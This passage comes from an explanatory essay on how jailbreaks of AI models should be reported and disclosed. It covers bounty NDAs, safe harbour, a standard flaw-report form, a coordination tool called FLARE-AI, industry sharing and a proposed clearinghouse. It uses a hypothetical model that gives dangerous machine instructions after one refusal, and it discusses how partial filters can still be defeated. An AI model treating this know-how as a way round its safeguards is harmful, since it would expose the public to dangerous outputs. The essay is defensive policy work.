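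Anthropic has much looser rules for ordinary security flaws. It supports researchers' right to publish, asks them to agree on the timing and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But researchers still have to wait for written confirmation before telling anyone about a flaw, and the policy doesn't limit how long that may take.

The public summaries of the biological NDAs contain no such promise about other companies. Someone who found a prompt that worked on both Claude and GPT-5.6 might therefore break their agreement with one developer by reporting it to the other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want explicit exceptions for warning governments and other affected developers. They would eventually have an independent clearinghouse give these warnings. Full prompts and harmful outputs, where the reasons for secrecy are strongest, would stay confidential, but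 researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period.

Both authors work in this field, so they know the channels from experience. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Gleave's organisation could benefit from better-funded and more open testing, but he also has something to lose by criticising companies whose models it tests.

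Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports by email without an application, so the complaint that rejected applicants have nowhere safe to report a biological or chemical jailbreak is too broad. But Anthropic's policy doesn't commit the company to grade such a report, pay for it or tell the sender about a fix.

Strict terms may also put off the people companies want to attract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biological bounty but considered the NDA "a lot to ask". A few forum comments don't show how many skilled testers stay away. But according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

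### Safe harbour

Testing a model for dangerous answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, because a tester asks for the same things as an attacker. The developer could close the tester's account or sue. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to do either to researchers who act in good faith and follow stated rules.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and more than 20 other researchers called on AI companies to promise good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. The technical promise is harder to keep because a company's automated systems cannot easily tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one. The group therefore suggested that independent reviewers could help decide who gets protected access.

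Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause, which promises legal protection, in 67% of company policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. But such a clause doesn't necessarily protect someone who tests for jailbreaks, even if it's in the same document as the AI rules.

Anthropic, for example, promises not to take legal action against researchers who, in its sole judgement, make a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities under its rules. Its 2025 policy excludes red-teaming from the vulnerabilities it covers, but also invites people to report jailbreaks by email. The policy doesn't clearly protect people who accept that invitation from being sued, although suing them would embarrass the company. The safe-harbour section also doesn't mention account suspensions.

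Some of the conditions fit jailbreak testing badly. Researchers must not keep any data they collect. This is sensible for a customer's messages found by accident, but taken literally, it would also stop a tester from keeping the transcript of a test. The rules also forbid threats to disclose a flaw irresponsibly. Anthropic might see it as a threat if a tester says they will publish in 90 days whether or not the flaw is fixed.

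The biological bounties offer more practical protection, because participants have explicit permission to attack the model. Anthropic's programme also gives them separate access for this purpose. Testers get this protection only if the company accepts them and they sign the NDA, so those who want to stay free to publish are the least protected.

A company can only make promises on its own behalf. It can't stop a prosecutor from charging a tester who has generated strict-liability material, and it can't give a foreign researcher access to a model that the government has closed to foreigners, as happened with Fable 5.

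## Passing a report to every affected developer

Suppose Model M's developer reads the tester's report and blocks the answer within a week. Another company's model may still reveal the dial setting when asked the same questions, and that company won't know unless someone tells it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

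FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, tried the same attacks on four leading models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models and none against the two strongest. Some of a developer's competitors may therefore urgently need a report that others don't need at all, and a tester who has tried only one model can't tell which competitors need it.

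The tester could run the prompts on other companies' models to find out, but each trial leaves the prompts in another company's logs and may break another set of terms. This testing also misses products that other firms have built on Model M. As Longpre and Appel point out, the public often doesn't know which model a product uses, so nobody has a complete list of the companies that should hear about a flaw.

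Even with such a list, the tester would have to fill in a different form for each company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more. An NDA with one developer may also forbid the tester from telling the others.

### How software security handles shared flaws

Software companies have the same problem when many of them build one faulty piece of code into their products. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has acted as a go-between. It runs its cases on a platform called VINCE, short for Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. A typical case goes like this:

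1. **Intake.** The finder sends a report, and CERT/CC's experts decide whether it needs coordination.
2. **Notice.** CERT/CC privately tells the affected companies it can identify, including those the finder had never heard of.
3. **Embargo.** The companies get a limited time to prepare fixes.
4. **Advisory.** CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability note describing the flaw. It can also assign a CVE number, a standard label that lets everyone refer to the same flaw by the same name.

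Barton-Cooper and Gleave admire this system because no single company owns the finding or can suppress it indefinitely. CERT/CC can also look for the same weakness in other companies' products, which a finder who has tested one product usually can't do.

Jailbreaks fit this procedure less well than ordinary software flaws. A software advisory usually tells customers which version to install, but most companies run their models on their own servers and can change them without telling anyone. Longpre and colleagues note that users often can't see which version they are using, and that a flaw may be impossible to reproduce after the fix. Customers of Model M would have nothing to install, so an advisory would mainly show them how the developer had handled the problem and warn firms that had built products on the model.

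It is also harder to say when a jailbreak is fixed than when a software bug is. A program either contains the faulty line of code or doesn't, but a fix for a jailbreak might only reduce how often Model M gives the dial setting, for example from 18% of conversations to 1%.

### The standard report form of 2025

Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a common form for AI flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). If every company accepted it, the tester would only have to write one report. For Model M, it might contain:

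| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model M, with the exact version |
| Times | When the tester ran the 50 conversations |
| Description | After one refusal, the model explains how to start the machine |
| Frequency | 9 of 50 conversations |
| Policy violated | The developer's ban on helping people start the machine |
| How to reproduce it | Messages 1, 3 and 5, with the settings |
| Tags for sorting | Dangerous instructions; may affect other models |

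The tester can complete this form without quoting message 6. Only the instructions for reproducing the flaw contain the prompts, so a coordinator could send those instructions to affected developers and a version of the report without them to everyone else.

The co-authors also proposed an AI Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send the reports to model developers, the suppliers of their training data, the sites that host models, app makers and government agencies. It would publish the reports after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center, rather than the tester or the developer, would set the length of the delay and consider requests for more time.

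### FLARE-AI, step by step

FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, puts part of this proposal into practice. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's security form, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database. Nine have some route to public disclosure. Eight coordinate with other organisations, though the survey counted any system with a process for this, however rarely used. The forms range from 7 to 53 fields.

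The 49 experts they consulted in the summer of 2025 came from 32 organisations, and nine worked for AI developers. Some of the security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. People who report flaws wanted few questions, while those who receive reports wanted a lot of detail. FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both by asking only the questions that apply to a given report:

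1. The three yes-or-no questions described earlier ask about past harm, possible misuse and child sexual abuse material. Reports involving abuse material stop there, and the answers about harm and misuse sort the rest into four types: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards.
2. The reporter names the affected system and can add contact details. Someone who doesn't know which model a product uses can choose "unknown".
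3. The reporter describes the flaw and its effects, and can attach evidence. Only six fields are compulsory, and the longest version has 30.
4. The software turns the answers into a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other programs can process it. A recipient's software can recognise "Model M" as a product and link it to its developer.
5. The reporter downloads the file and chooses who should get it. The form preselects developers, coordinators and databases that seem relevant.

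For message 6, the tester would answer "no", "yes" and "no" to the sorting questions, so it would probably be a vulnerability report. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy of reports, and a tester who prefers to contact the companies directly can download the file without sending it to anyone through the system.

At launch, though, the last step mostly produced a list of intended recipients. Zhu and colleagues called the site a demo and said it delivered reports only to a few unnamed organisations that had agreed to receive them. One working route leads to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, where CERT/CC and the institute's AI security team review the reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure to other companies. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called the project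 early-stage and dependent on AI companies choosing to engage.

### Dangerous text in a FLARE-AI report

The sorting questions stop a report about an abuse image, but the form has no similar check for dangerous instructions. The tester could paste message 6 into the description or attach the whole transcript, then send the report to every recipient on the list. The system scans free text for personal data, but that scan might remove the tester's phone number and would leave the dial setting.

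Some of the features planned by Longpre and colleagues would limit the damage. Access controls would give incident databases only public information and developers the full technical details, and encryption would protect reports in transit. But someone would still have to decide which details are public, and the appendices contain no rule for weapon instructions.

Child-safety groups wanted people reporting abuse images to send the evidence to the proper authorities and file a separate, cleaned-up report through FLARE-AI. Some of the groups wanted that report to contain no free text. A similar approach would suit message 6: the tester could file the masked version and offer the developer the full transcript by a secure route. A hash commitment to the full transcript would let each recipient check later that everyone had received the same text.

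The plans include one-way hashing of reporters' identifiers, but unless the system adds a secret value, someone can guess an email address from its plain hash as easily as a masked word. The paper's sample file also shows the reporter's email address in readable form, so a tester who wants to stay anonymous would need to leave it out.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Six large companies already have a private arrangement for sharing jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's director, Meserole (2026), listed them in testimony to Congress as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

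- flaws in AI models, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as the people trying to break into a model and the methods they use
- dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Companies may use what they receive only for safety and security. If Anthropic shared a jailbreak of Claude, for example, Google could use it to test Gemini or train a filter, but not to advertise Claude's weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. The Forum also built legal protections into the arrangement, because competitors that exchange information risk violating antitrust law.

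The public knows little about how much the companies share. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, says that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols, and that this supported efforts to make their models safer. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks they shared, which companies contributed or how quickly anyone fixed anything. The most specific report of companies using the Forum concerns a commercial threat. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese companies copying their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post relaying Bloomberg's reporting. The post is weak evidence, and it doesn't cover dangerous answers.

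An outside tester can't report directly to this system. The tester would have to report to one member and hope it told the others. The agreement allows the member to do this but doesn't require it. SpaceXAI isn't a member, so it might never hear about a jailbreak that also worked on Grok. The Forum planned to try sharing with other AI companies and was exploring ways to include governments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the existing channel heavily and publish figures on its use.

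### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose a separate organisation that would do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software flaws. It would have four functions:

1. **Take in reports.** Outside researchers and ordinary users could report all year round. The organisation would check who they were and have them sign an NDA with clear limits.
2. **Grade them.** It would use one severity scale for all companies and ask outside specialists to check whether a model's output was really dangerous.
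3. **Coordinate the fix and the disclosure.** It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited embargo, and help developers share their fixes.
4. **Reward researchers and publish statistics.** It would pay bounties with money from the AI companies and help researchers publish their work with credit. It would also publish how often people had broken each model, how severe the jailbreaks were and how long the fixes took.

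For Model M, the clearinghouse could settle several questions that the tester can't settle alone. It could have an expert check the dial setting, try the prompts on other models and publish the time to a fix even if the developer preferred not to. Identity checks would make it harder for an attacker to join as a researcher, but they would also exclude testers who want to stay anonymous.

Industry funding could make the clearinghouse reluctant to criticise its funders. The proposal partly addresses this by involving all the leading developers, since an organisation with many funders depends less on any one of them. But all the funders might prefer low severity ratings. Outsiders could use the published statistics to spot unusually mild grades for one developer, but not a scale that was too mild for everyone.

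Telling governments at the same time as developers could also discourage companies from cooperating. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to regulation. The shutdown of Fable 5 gives them a concrete reason to worry. A clearinghouse could reduce this risk by sending officials a graded report instead of a raw one. A rating of CJS-0 might have calmed the Fable 5 dispute. However, if companies could keep a serious finding from the government, the clearinghouse would be much less useful to the public.

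The US government already has what it calls a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which collects ordinary software flaws found by AI models. It checks the flaws, removes duplicates and discloses the rest through VINCE, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It does not cover prompts that get a model to explain a weapon. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

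A bill in the US House of Representatives would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a national database of them, according to Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*.

### Too many reports

A system that makes it easy to contact dozens of organisations can also overwhelm them with bad reports. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, raised this problem in Knight's article and added that a reporting scheme needs the backing of a credible organisation.

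The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* describes how Apple capped reports of ordinary software flaws and imposed a 30-day wait after a flood of AI-written reports, many about flaws that didn't exist. An Italian start-up then found a serious flaw in macOS and couldn't report it until Apple got in touch.

A clearinghouse could sort the reports once for all the companies. Security researchers who tested FLARE-AI suggested using software that recognises reports with similar meanings, since one jailbreak can produce hundreds of reports with slightly different wording. But automatic sorting could discard a new jailbreak because it resembled an old one, so a person would need to check at least a sample of the rejected reports.

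### A target for attackers

An organisation that collects working jailbreaks for many models would be a target for attackers, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that FLARE-AI stores nothing centrally and lets each reporter decide where a report goes.

This protects the website but not the reports, because every recipient still has a copy. FLARE-AI sends some reports by email, so a thief could look for the prompts in a dozen inboxes instead of one database. A coordinator also has to keep the prompts while it tests models and waits for fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the clearinghouse also host shared sets of jailbreaks for training filters, which would be more useful to a thief than a single report. They say it should do this securely but don't explain how.

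The clearinghouse could limit what a break-in would expose by keeping its public website and grading records on one system and the encrypted prompts on another that only a few staff could open. It could also delete a prompt after every developer had confirmed a fix and keep only a hash commitment. But then it couldn't use the prompt to test next year's models, which may have the same weakness.

Attackers could steal dangerous material even without a clearinghouse, because the Forum's members already exchange collections of jailbreaks and each developer stores the reports it receives. A clearinghouse would add another place to attack, and its security would have to be at least as good as the developers' own.

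### More recipients, more leaks

If each company that receives the prompts has an independent 1% chance of leaking them before a fix, the chance of at least one leak among a dozen recipients is about 11% (1 − 0.99^12), though real companies differ in their security.

The coordinator can limit the risk of a leak by testing the models first and sending the prompts only to developers whose models fail. If three of the twelve models are vulnerable, the chance of a leak falls to about 3%. The other nine developers could get a short warning without the prompts. The coordinator would need permission to attack all twelve models, and it would hold any dangerous answers they gave.

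Developers also can't fix a jailbreak if it is kept secret from them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that FAR.AI's jailbreaks combined simple techniques that were already public, so an attacker may find the same jailbreak without a leak. This strengthens the case for warning every vulnerable developer, but it also suggests that blocking one prompt does little if hundreds of others work. Reports that explained the shared weakness would help developers most, but they would also help an attacker most if they leaked.

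### Embargoes across several developers

An embargo is simple when one company has one flaw to fix, but harder when several developers are affected. Suppose Model M's developer needs two weeks to fix a flaw, a second developer needs three months and a third never replies. If the coordinator waits for everyone, the third developer can keep the flaw secret forever. If the coordinator publishes the prompts after two weeks, attackers can use them on the other two models.

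A fixed deadline prevents the third company from blocking publication, but the public may learn of the flaw while that company's model is still vulnerable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal to allow only a general account at the deadline would reduce this risk. A general account could still help an attacker guess the method, but it would also put pressure on the company that had ignored the report, and the coordinator could leave out the names of models that were still vulnerable.

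Partial fixes make it harder to decide when to end an embargo. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The coordinator could rerun the test after the fix and publish the new success rate instead of calling the flaw fixed. The developers and the coordinator would still have to agree beforehand on how low the rate must be to end the embargo.

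There may never be a complete fix for open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them and the developer can't add a filter to those copies. An embargo gives the developer time to improve its next model, but it doesn't make existing copies safer. Firms that run the model for customers can still add their own filters, which is one reason to include them among the recipients. Early warning also helps developers of closed models with the same weakness, because they can block the prompts before the embargo ends. If the coordinator then publishes only a general account, users of the old open copies will have less help in repeating the attack.
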